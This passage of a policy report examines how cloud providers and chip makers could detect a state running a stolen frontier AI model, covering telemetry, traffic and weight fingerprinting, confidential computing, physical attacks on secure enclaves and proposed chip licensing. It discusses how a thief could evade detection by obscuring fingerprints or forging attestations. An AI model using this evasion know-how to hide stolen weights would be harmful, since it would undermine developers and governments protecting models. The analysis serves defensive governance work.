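Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls the machine can forge the chip's readings or replay old ones. On an ordinary cloud server, the provider controls the underlying software, so it can trust the readings. In colocation, the tenant controls the whole machine, so the landlord would need its own probe or meter. When several customers share a chip, the software that divides it hides the detailed readings, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). That problem hardly arises here, because a stolen frontier model takes up whole servers.

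### Is it AI, is it inference, and is it the stolen model?

The provider can answer "Is it AI?" quite reliably, but the answer is nearly worthless. Few people would rent eight B300s for anything else.

Knowing whether a customer is running inference is somewhat more useful. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers what they intend to do and compare the answers with the measurements. A provider would then have reason to question a customer that claims to be training a weather model but serves text around the clock. This check would not catch a front company that truthfully says it is running a language model.

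Identifying a particular stolen model is much harder, because the measurements mostly depend on a model's design. A chip takes as long to multiply by 0.31 as by 0.62, so two models with the same number and size of layers do almost the same work, even if their weights are completely different.

Researchers can recover a good deal about a model's design. *Energon* (2025) reports identifying a model's family from a GPU's power and heat with more than 89% accuracy on average, and getting the numbers of layers and attention heads right every time. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise 20 language models on one provider's machines. On another provider's machines, it identified the right model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier system, WAVE, that told families of inference programs apart with 87% to 93% accuracy. But its measurements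 made the programs 13 to 54 times slower, which a paying customer would notice.

If a stolen model's design is secret, its trace would match no public model, which would be unusual and could expose the thief. But some lawful customers also run unpublished models of their own. The developer could tell providers how many layers to look for, but it would then be sharing trade secrets with companies in several countries.

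The best evidence that a provider could identify a specific model, and not just its design, comes from network traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten fairly small open models. Using only the size, timing and direction of the data packets, their classifier identified the model correctly 97.7% of the time, and 92% of the time with 20 models.

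Two of the ten models had the same underlying design, because one was made by training the other further in science. The classifier still distinguished them almost perfectly. Further training changes what a model writes and how long its answers are, which affects the traffic even though the words are encrypted. Models of similar design therefore don't always produce similar traffic, at least when an observer can watch individual conversations.

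A provider looking for a stolen model would be in a weaker position than Pouryousef and colleagues were. Their classifier picked from a fixed list of models, and a classifier of this kind will mislabel a model that isn't on the list as one that is. They also had labelled recordings of each model on the list. Only the developer could make such recordings of a closed model, and it would have to guess which chips and software the thief was using. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to about 70% in a test where the researchers reworded the prompts.

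### Why false alarms swamp rare cases

Suppose that 20,000 customers run language models on rented servers and that two of them are running a stolen one. Suppose also that a test could detect stolen models as well as Rahman and Tajdari's test detects training, catching 98.9% of the real cases and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. The customer numbers are invented, and no such test exists.

*correct alarms = 2 × 0.989 ≈ 2*

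*false alarms = 19,998 × 0.0306 ≈ 612*

The test finds both thieves, but only about one alarm in 300 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Repeating the test helps only if the errors are random, but some lawful customers would trigger it every time because of the work they do. Kimpson and colleagues expect this problem with their own detector, since a company that processes documents in large batches may produce a rhythm much like that of training.

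Combining the test with customer screening would shorten the list. Suppose 5% of lawful customers have unclear owners, and so does one of the two thieves. If the provider investigates only customers who set off the alarm and have unclear owners, it has about 31 innocent customers and one thief to look into. That is manageable, but the provider would miss the other thief.

Even investigating all 614 alarms might be affordable. At $5,000 each, the investigations would cost about $3.1 million, whereas the 20,000 customers would pay about $15 billion a year if each rented one server of eight B300s. The main difficulty is settling each case, which an investigator could do with the weights but not with the company's papers or the power readings.

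### Matching the file

If a provider could read a customer's files, it could compare their hashes with a list supplied by developers, who wouldn't have to hand over the weights. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the whole file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whether the file holds a sentence or 2 TB of weights. Identical files always have the same hash, and the chance that two different files share one by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so false alarms would not be a problem.

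A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing a single weight produces an entirely different hash. This is useful for detecting tampering, but it means the hash can't show that two files are nearly the same. Ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning a model, storing it at lower precision or converting it for different software, also produce a new hash.

A match would therefore be close to proof that the customer has the stolen file, but the lack of one would be very weak evidence that they don't. Developers could catch more copies by supplying a separate hash for each layer, since an altered copy would still match on any layers left unchanged. The check would mostly catch thieves who were careless or in a hurry.

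### Recognising an altered model

A model fingerprint measures how similar two models are, so it can still identify a model after some changes. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) sorts fingerprints by what the checker needs to see. Some compare the models' weights. Others compare their internal activity as they process text, which usually requires access to the running model. Behavioural fingerprints compare only the models' answers to chosen prompts.

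*AttnDiff* (2026) shows how well three earlier methods can still match a model to its source after further training. Two of the methods use the weights, and the third uses the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The paper compares the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with six public models derived from it. A result of 1 means a perfect match.

| Derived model | Tokens of further training | Two methods based on weights | Method based on token scores |
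|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 and 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.999 and 0.995 | 1.000 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 and 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 and 0.731 | 0.703 |
| CodeLLaMA | 500 billion | 0.530 and 0.511 | 0.783 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 and 0.510 | 0.637 |

Light fine-tuning barely affects the scores, and the methods based on weights fail only after a very large amount of further training. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and CodeLLaMA's 500 billion is a quarter of that. A thief who wanted to obscure the fingerprint this way would have to pay for much of the training that the theft was meant to avoid, and would be doing the kind of work that providers detect best. The amount of training isn't the only factor, though, since the method based on token scores did worse on Chinese-LLaMA-2 than on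 CodeLLaMA.

*FNF* (2026) compares patterns of internal activity and reports that this can identify a derived model even after someone has repackaged its weights in a different shape. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by how it refuses harmful requests. That fingerprint survives fine-tuning, lower precision and merging with other models, but it weakens when someone breaks the model's safety training, so it is a poor choice against a hacking unit, which would want to remove the refusals anyway.

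A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before anyone steals it. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether planted fingerprints survive when a model is compressed to lower precision or fine-tuned on one of two public datasets. The fingerprints still worked after compression, and most survived fine-tuning almost perfectly.

These results come mainly from open models, many of them small. Checking for a stolen frontier model should work similarly, but reading and comparing terabytes of weights takes more effort, and the developer would have to prepare a reference from its own secret copy.

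### Who can question the model?

Fingerprints based on a model's answers can be checked without reading the weights, but someone has to be able to query the model. If a state offers a stolen model to the public as a national service, the original developer can sign up and test it without the provider's involvement. If the model serves only forty analysts, neither the developer nor the provider can log in to query it.

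Investigators might still come across text the model has written, for instance in phishing emails or in code left on a victim's computer. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found that a model's writing contains recognisable traces. Their method could tell apart even lightly adapted versions of the same base model, although it was less accurate on paraphrased text. Matching a text to the model wouldn't prove theft, because whoever generated it may have had an account with the developer. But if the developer searched its records and found no matching request, it would have reason to suspect that a copy was running elsewhere.

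An exact comparison of answers can fail even for a perfect copy. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the same model produces slightly different numbers on an A100 than on an H100, and that the serving software also makes a difference. These differences are regular enough to identify the chip and software from the answers. Identification was perfect when the model always chose its most likely token, and 76% to 80% accurate in many setups when the choice involved some randomness. If a public service is suspected of using a stolen model, its answers could give investigators a hint about the hardware behind it.

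### What contracts and privacy law allow

Providers' contracts distinguish data about the machines from data belonging to the customer, which includes weights, prompts and answers. Heim and colleagues find that providers don't look at customers' data without permission, except to keep the service working or when the law compels them. A provider can therefore study chip-hours, power and network volumes fairly freely, but it would usually need consent or a legal order to calculate a hash of the customer's model.

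Detailed readings from inside the chips fall in between. Heim and colleagues say a provider that wanted to use them to count each customer's operations by type should explain in its terms of service what it collects and why. They think this would need little change to existing policies.

Privacy law also imposes limits. The European Union's data protection regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for each purpose for using personal data. A power reading for a whole server reveals almost nothing about a person, while prompts can contain names, medical details and private messages. An American provider that passed records about European customers to the US government could also be drawn into the long dispute over transatlantic data transfers.

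A legal order would overcome most of these obstacles. But investigators normally need grounds for suspicion to get one, and the measurements a provider may lawfully study don't distinguish a thief from other customers. A tip from an intelligence agency or the model's developer is more likely to provide those grounds. If the server is in Malaysia or Japan, the order would generally have to come from the authorities there.

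Governments could instead require providers to check for known stolen files. Some already require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, as Heim and colleagues note. For a similar duty to cover model weights, a trusted body would need to keep a list of the stolen files' hashes, and providers would need the right to scan files that customers regard as trade secrets. Encrypting the model while it runs could defeat the scan, unless the customer agreed to a check inside the protected part of the machine.

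A provider could also ask in the contract for permission to check the customer's model. An automated check that returned only "match" or "no match" would reveal little about a lawful customer's model. Many AI companies would probably still refuse, since the weights may be the most valuable thing they own, so a provider couldn't treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

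## Does confidential computing hide the model?

Confidential computing can hide a stolen model from the company that rents out the server. The provider can't read the weights, prompts or answers, though it still knows which account is paying, how many chips it uses and for how long. The protection works well against someone who controls the machine only through software, but it is much weaker against anyone who can physically open the server, which usually includes the owner.

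Customers can encrypt a model file on a rented disk without special hardware. But chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so on an ordinary server the provider's administrators could copy a running model from memory. Confidential computing protects the model in memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that it separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

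### How a protected machine starts

A model passes through the server's main processor on its way to the accelerators, so both need protection. The processor runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer, and encrypts its memory with a key that the provider's software never holds. Nvidia has published little about how its accelerators do their part. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from experiments on an H100. The whole process runs roughly as follows:

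1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each accelerator and issues a certificate for it. Processors from Intel and AMD also have keys that lead back to their makers.
2. The provider starts the machine in protected mode, and the accelerator checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it.
3. The accelerator and the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. An H100 uses 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
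4. A firewall blocks the provider from the accelerator's protected memory and nearly all of its controls.
5. The accelerator produces an attestation, a signed report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine.
6. The customer's checking program confirms that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the certificates are still valid and that the measurements match published values.
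7. The customer sends the decryption key for the weights. The virtual machine decrypts the file and passes it to the accelerator through an encrypted channel.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's control registers from the provider's side. In protected mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned nonzero values. Nvidia doesn't document what those registers do, so it is hard to judge whether the exposed values matter.

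Attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) stresses that it doesn't prove the code is correct. Attestation is even less useful for telling whether a model is stolen. In the sequence above, the weights arrive after the report, so a provider that saw the report would learn nothing about them from it.

### Which hardware can protect a frontier model

Intel's version for processors is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's accelerators need a processor with one of these or, in Nvidia's newest system, Nvidia's own processors. The table shows how each generation would handle the 2 TB model from the earlier examples.

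| Accelerators | What one customer can protect together | Hardware for a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | One chip, or all the chips in a server | Four servers of H100s or two of H200s |
| B200 | Up to eight chips, with encrypted links | Two servers |
| B300 | One, two, four or eight chips, with encrypted links | One server |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 accelerators and 36 processors in one cabinet | Part of one cabinet |

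Confidential computing now supports work spread over several accelerators, so Ansari's April 2026 statement that it did not yet do so is out of date. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on eight protected B200s. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two isolated customers on one B300 server, each with two chips. A software bug kept them from testing all eight of the server's chips, but Nvidia documents that configuration as supported.

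A B300 server is the simplest option for a small intelligence unit because the whole model fits in one protected group. If a model needs several servers, the customer must also protect the traffic between them, and neither paper measured how much that slows the model down. Yin and Wang also found a gap in the B300's attestation, because the customer can't yet verify the provider's software that configures the switches between the chips.

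Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, removes some of these limits. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain, and Nvidia says it is in full production.

### How much slower it is

The accelerator hardly slows down, because the firewall protects its memory without encrypting it. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed for the multiplications that make up most of a model's work. The bottleneck is the encrypted connection between the processor and the accelerator, where a single program's transfers ran at about a fifth of normal speed. Software that makes many small transfers slows down the most.

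| Study | Test | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software, model with 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software, small model | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, default settings | 13–27% |
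| Yin and Wang | One B300, one setting changed | 1–5%, compared with an unprotected chip using the same setting |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing, but they published some unfavorable results, which makes the favorable ones easier to believe. The models they tested were much smaller than Kimi K3. The largest that Asad and Grunseid tested had 397 billion parameters, a seventh of K3's total, and lost between 2% and 11% of its output, depending on prompt length.

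For a fleet of a thousand agents, a 3% loss would raise the number of B300 servers from 143 to 148, while a 27% loss would raise it to 196. A small unit might not notice the difference, because its chips are idle most of the time. Yin and Wang measured a 1.1% loss in their test of a lightly loaded service.

Starting the model can take longer under confidential computing. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote. If eight chips load in parallel at those rates, a 2 TB model would take about 19 minutes with the standard software and a little over half a minute with their loader.

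### What the provider can still see

When protected mode is on, a provider can't use its normal software to look at customers' models. Before protected mode, customers had to rely on the provider's promise not to look.

| The provider loses | The provider keeps |
|---|---|
| The weights, and so any chance to match their hash or fingerprint | The account, the contract and the payments |
| The prompts and answers | The number and type of chips, and the hours |
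| The customer's programs while they run | Power draw and heat |
| Most detailed readings from inside the accelerator | The volume, timing and network addresses of internet traffic |
| | The fact that protected mode is on |

Confidential computing weakens the file checks discussed earlier more than any other method, and those checks were the only ones that could come close to proving theft. A legal order doesn't restore them by itself, because the provider has nothing readable to hand over. Confidential computing doesn't affect the evidence that identifies the customer. A provider can still do the due diligence that the November 2026 rule expects, because the rule depends on who receives the computing and how much they receive.

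Confidential computing also doesn't prevent physical measurements, such as metering the power cable, although these give little indication of whose model is running. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, each protected chip drew 545 watts, compared with 577 for an unprotected one doing nearly the same work.

Some information also leaks from inside the machine. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the accelerator but left most of the accompanying metadata readable. They also saw a timing difference that might reveal the size of some memory transfers, and they reported their findings to Nvidia. These leaks might help someone study how the machine is working, but the weights stayed encrypted on the paths the researchers could examine.

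If the customer agreed, the automated check for stolen weights described earlier could run inside the protected machine, and attestation would show the provider that the approved program was there. Ansari thinks this use of confidential computing needs more research before regulators can rely on it.

Confidential computing protects secrecy but doesn't guarantee service, so the provider can still switch the server off at any time.

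### Why a ban would cost security

A government could forbid cloud providers to offer protected mode to some or all customers, to try to stop thieves from hiding, but the same feature also makes models harder to steal. When an American developer runs its model in another company's data center, confidential computing keeps the weights away from that company's administrators and from any hacker who takes over their accounts. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights recommended it for this reason. VentureBeat makes a similar case for the Vera Rubin cabinet, arguing that customers can now verify the protection cryptographically instead of relying on a contract.

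Hospitals and banks have good reasons to hide their data from a cloud provider. A ban on confidential computing would leave that data more exposed, and a state with a stolen model could still rent an ordinary server and hope that the provider did not inspect it.

A narrower rule makes more sense. Providers could offer protected mode freely for small jobs and check customers more carefully before renting them whole servers in that mode for months. Most of the burden would then fall on the few customers who could run a frontier model. A request for protected mode would be weak evidence of anything, and it will become weaker if the slowdown stays near 3% and companies start using the mode by default.

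### Who vouches for the machine

The customer decides whether to trust an attestation, but checking one requires information from the chip makers. For its accelerators, Nvidia publishes the approved measurements and runs a service that reports whether each certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. Nvidia can also do the whole check in its own cloud and return a signed result. It says it collects IP addresses and the accelerator's unique identity when it does this. If a front company checked its rented servers this way, Nvidia, an American company, would briefly hold a record linking those chips to an IP address.

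Customers can avoid some of that contact. Intel offers a checking service that can examine Nvidia's reports locally, although it still gets the approved measurements and certificate status from Nvidia. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for isolated sites, Trust Outpost, which stores copies of this information. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it.

Nvidia could refuse to vouch for a machine by revoking the accelerator's certificate or by refusing to license the product. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that checking programs can report a certificate as revoked, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users who get that result to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. Nvidia's terms for confidential computing require a paid licence for commercial use and let Nvidia audit usage records, normally no more than once a year (NVIDIA,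 2026). The terms don't mention revoking a certificate based on who rents the chip.

Either step would work better against a blacklisted company than against a hidden tenant. A certificate identifies a chip, which may serve dozens of customers over its life. If Nvidia revoked the certificate because of one customer, the next one would suffer. Nvidia would also have to know about the tenant, and if it did, it could simply warn the provider.

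Revoking the certificate doesn't turn the accelerator off either. (Designing chips that won't work without approval is a separate proposal.) The customer controls the program that checks certificates and could accept a revoked one, but would then have less reason to believe that the machine was genuine. A state with an urgent use for the model might take that risk, though a cautious one might not.

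A chip maker might also be able to help someone break the protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell. The post argues that a government with legal power over both the chip maker and the cloud provider could then break the protection. It suggests a national security letter, but those cover only certain customer records, so the US government would presumably need a different kind of order. Neither company has confirmed that it keeps such keys.

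### What the physical attacks showed

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that people with physical access to protected servers could carry out. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected Intel systems with an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, affected current servers.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted the secret that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine, and the machine's status was fully up to date. With that secret, they could forge reports that passed the standard checks. They also extracted keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

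The team didn't read the memory of an Nvidia accelerator. But with a false report from the processor, they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and pass the check while running the work unprotected. A customer who relied on that check would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, whose owner could then read the weights without breaking into the accelerator.

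Opening the accelerator would be much harder. Gu and colleagues say that its dense packaging means such an attack has a high chance of destroying the chip.

Software updates can't fix the weakness because it lies in the way the processors encrypt memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The B200 and B300 servers in the performance tests both used Xeon 6 processors. *TEE.fail* also says that Intel's product is still not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position and planned no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. Almost a year later, *TEE Anchor* (2026) concluded that waiting for robust hardware fixes was still unrealistic.

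*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from an older AMD server chip, the EPYC Milan. An administrator might therefore not need to enter the building to attack a server that still relies on that chip. New B300 servers use later processors. The Vera Rubin cabinet uses Nvidia's own processors, so results for Intel and AMD don't automatically apply to it, but that doesn't prove it is safe.

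### Owners, operators and thieves

The chip makers never promised protection against a determined owner of the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the customer trusts whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically. So how well the model is protected depends on which of the companies between the chips and the customer wants to see it.

A cloud company can open the servers in its own data center. A colocation landlord can open a tenant's server too, although the tenant might notice. A reseller that only manages accounts can't. Unlike the data center's owner, which employs the guards, an outside criminal would first have to get past guards and cameras.

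Most owners still wouldn't try. They would need specialists, they would probably break their contracts, and one employee who talked could ruin the business. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the forum post, says confidential computing is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". That seems a fair description of its effect on an ordinary provider, since it makes inspection too expensive to do on a hunch or as a routine check. A host government with a strong tip, an intelligence service and control of the building could probably still do it.

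Confidential computing therefore protects the thief well against curious employees, automated scans and other hackers, but much less against an owner with a reason to investigate. That owner could obtain the weights and learn what the state was asking the model. An honest developer faces the same risk when it sends its weights to a data center whose owner might be working for a foreign government. Attestation alone may not show whether a machine is in a well-guarded building or a laboratory. The forum post points out that a machine in a basement could produce a report that looked just like one from Google's cloud, because Google did not sign a statement that the cloud machine was in its custody.

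Several projects aim to add that missing statement. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a protected machine is in a known data center, and *TEE Anchor* would have an organisation endorse its own machines. Intel has published a standard that lets an operator sign endorsements for particular processors, though the tools for it had not been released when the forum post appeared. Microsoft's cloud already provides such an endorsement.

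These endorsements would help an honest developer more than a thief. They assure the customer that a reputable company is guarding the server, but a thief also wants to hide from that company. Large cloud providers with good physical security are also more likely to check a new customer's identity. A small provider that doesn't check identities may offer the same protected mode, but the thief would have little assurance about who could open the machine.

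## Could chips refuse to run unlicensed models?

No accelerator on sale in December 2026 checks whether its user has a right to the model it is running. Chip makers could probably build one that does, but replacing the chips already in use would take years. The new chips would also have to refuse every unregistered private or altered model, because a thief could pass a stolen model off as one of those. Existing checks show where a chip is, and a stolen model on a rented server passes them because the server is where it should be.

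### Four things a chip could prove

Proposals for "secure" chips tend to mix up four different claims.

| Proposal | What it proves | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a stolen model on a lawfully exported server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is in a permitted country | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips | None |
| Usage licence | Somebody has authorised this chip to run for a while | Designs on paper; a firmware version may be possible | None until somebody withdraws the licence |
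| Workload guarantee | The chip is doing a permitted kind or amount of work | Research | Very little, because running a model is usually permitted |
| Weight licence | The chip has loaded a permitted model | An idea, with no product | Could block it or leave a record |

Only a weight licence addresses theft directly, and it has received the least attention. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms, but none of them involves a chip checking which weights it has loaded.

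### Where the chip is

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the landmark times the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 km per millisecond, so

*greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 150 km per millisecond*

A chip that answers a landmark server in Johor within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 km away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow network can only make the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, someone would have to extract the chip's key and use it to answer from a machine closer to the landmark.

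Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years, or under $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. At the time, it confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data center GPUs, fewer than the roughly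 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The Chip Security Act, the bill most likely to change American chips, would not make them refuse to run unlicensed models. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster originally wanted rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. The version introduced that May dealt with location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that excludes consumer hardware, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves slowing chips down and collecting data on their use for later study.

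The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill in November. The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose inspections, statements from companies, or location signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), who describes herself as having no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, and that an operator who knows the date can arrange for the chips to be there.

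Other bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China and press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). None of this would affect a tenant who logs in from elsewhere. Tracking would help against a friendly host that relies on smuggled chips, and it would save BIS work, as the agency has too few staff to follow every shipment.

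### A weight licence, step by step

Nobody has published a full standard for a weight licence, but the parts are familiar from confidential computing and from phones that run only approved apps. A licence might work like this:

1. The developer divides the model file into blocks, computes a hash of each block, and signs the list of hashes with a private key.
2. The developer adds conditions. An open model's licence could cover every chip in the world. A closed model's licence would name the chips or customers allowed to run it.
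3. A list keeper approves the developer's public key and sends chips a signed list of approved keys.
4. When a server starts, its accelerators check their own firmware and the program that will run the model.
5. As the weights arrive, a secure part of each chip computes the hashes and compares them with the developer's list.
6. If the hashes match and the conditions allow it, the model runs. Otherwise the chip refuses, slows down or makes a report.

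A signature proves that a model file is genuine, but a thief who copied a closed model would copy its signature too, and the stolen file would still pass the check. The licence therefore has to tie the model to particular chips. The developer would then have to update the licence whenever a server failed or a new data center opened.

The hashing itself takes little time. Eight B300s would need two minutes to hash a 2 TB model if each chip could hash 2 GB per second, about what one ordinary processor core can do. By comparison, Hyperstack's servers took 11 minutes just to load Kimi K3.

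The harder problem is that an accelerator multiplies whatever numbers the software supplies, and can't easily distinguish a language model's weights from the data in a weather simulation. The approved program in step 4 would have to identify the weights and prevent anything else from changing them afterwards. Licensing would then have to cover software as well as models, and customers who write their own programs, as many AI companies do, would need approval for each new version.

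### Altered, open and private models

Fine-tuning a model or storing it at lower precision changes the hashes, so each new version needs a new signature. Hugging Face, the main site for open models, grew from about one million models to two million in roughly a year up to autumn 2025. That is about 2,700 new models a day, too many to examine by hand, and it excludes companies' private models. Some customers leave the original weights unchanged and add a small separate file of adjustments, which would reduce the number of big files to check but not the number of signatures.

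The list keeper therefore has to decide what a chip should do with a model it doesn't recognise.

| Rule | Exact stolen copy | Stolen copy after ordinary fine-tuning | Burden on lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every unlisted model | Refused | Refused, unless the thief registers it as new | Every private or altered model needs a signature |
| Run everything except known stolen files | Refused once the developer reports the theft | Runs | Almost none |
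| Run unlisted models only if they are small | Refused | Refused | Falls on users of large models |

Exempting all unsigned models would make the system useless against theft, because a thief could present the stolen model as unsigned. Chips could instead check the hashes of files against a list of known stolen ones, but any change to a stolen file would change its hash, and the developer would have to know about the theft to list the file.

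An exemption by size looks the most promising, because small models are hardly worth stealing. If chips ran any unlisted model of up to 288 GB, the memory of one B300, a thief could fit a 2-trillion-parameter model under the limit only by storing each parameter in about 1.15 bits, which would probably ruin the model. The limit would have to apply to a whole group of linked chips, because a 2 TB model split across eight B300s takes up only 250 GB on each. The exemption also wouldn't cover a bank's fine-tuned version of Kimi K3, which would still need a signature.

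Registration would also need some proof that the applicant made the model. Otherwise a front company could fine-tune a stolen model slightly, register it, and get a valid licence. Ansari describes a possible answer called proof-of-learning. A developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, and a checker reruns short stretches of the training to confirm that each copy leads to the next. Someone who stole only the finished weights would not have the earlier copies. The method is still at the research stage, and checking a frontier model this way would mean giving somebody access to its training data.

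### Who would run the list

Whoever kept the list of licensed models would have a lot of power over the AI industry. If an American agency kept it, the agency would have to decide whether to approve Kimi K3, which the US government says Moonshot trained partly on answers from Claude. If the agency approved K3, it would license a model that the government regards as the product of illegitimate distillation. If it refused, customers everywhere would lose one of the best open models, and American developers would have one less competitor. Nvidia would face much the same choice if it kept the list, and K3's users are among its customers.

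A group of governments could share control over the chips' rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a chip that accepts new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved them. That would keep one government from quietly banning a rival's model, but it would also let a few governments, perhaps including the one that stole the model, block an urgent update. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative for training runs, and notes that nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one party doesn't respond.

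The list keeper's own signing key would be worth stealing too. Whoever had it could approve anything, until every chip received a new list.

### Licences that expire

A usage licence is simpler because the chip doesn't have to check the model. The chip runs until a set date, or for a set amount of work, and then needs a new signed licence. In a scheme that RAND researchers call offline licensing, a chip without a current licence drops to 1% of its performance. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

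At 1%, a server of eight B300s would generate about five tokens per second, enough for three of the forty analysts in the earlier example.

A more ambitious design spreads the control across the chip in up to 10,000 small security blocks, each guarding some logic that the chip needs. Each block keeps an allowance that shrinks with use, and it checks the signature on every new licence against a key fixed in the silicon at manufacture. A random number in each request prevents reuse of old licences. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip and the calculations go wrong. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

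A lawful provider would renew its licences routinely, and each renewal would also keep a hidden tenant's stolen model running. Once somebody discovers the tenant, withholding the next licence could stop servers that export rules can't switch off. If Speedmatrix's chips had needed a new licence every 90 days, the last of them would have stopped by February 21, 2027, 90 days after the company was blacklisted. Licensing would help most with a friendly host, where every other method is weak.

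Even rare mistakes would be disruptive. If one renewal in 10,000 failed by mistake, ByteDance would lose three or four of its 36,000 chips in Malaysia in each round of renewals. When a model is spread over eight chips, losing one usually stops all eight.

### What kind of work the chip does

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, proposes the best-known design for such chips, usually shortened to flexHEG. The design adds a guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's work against rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. In the strongest version, all data going to or from the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's reports.

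The main purpose is to let developers prove facts about training, such as having stayed within a treaty limit, without revealing how their models work. Such a limit would not affect someone running a stolen model, because a single server would take years to do as much computing as a large training run.

The same applies to proposals to restrict the links between chips. In one version, a chip could communicate quickly only with a fixed group of others and at less than 1 GB per second with everything else. This might hinder a large training run, but a complete copy of a frontier model fits in a group of eight chips.

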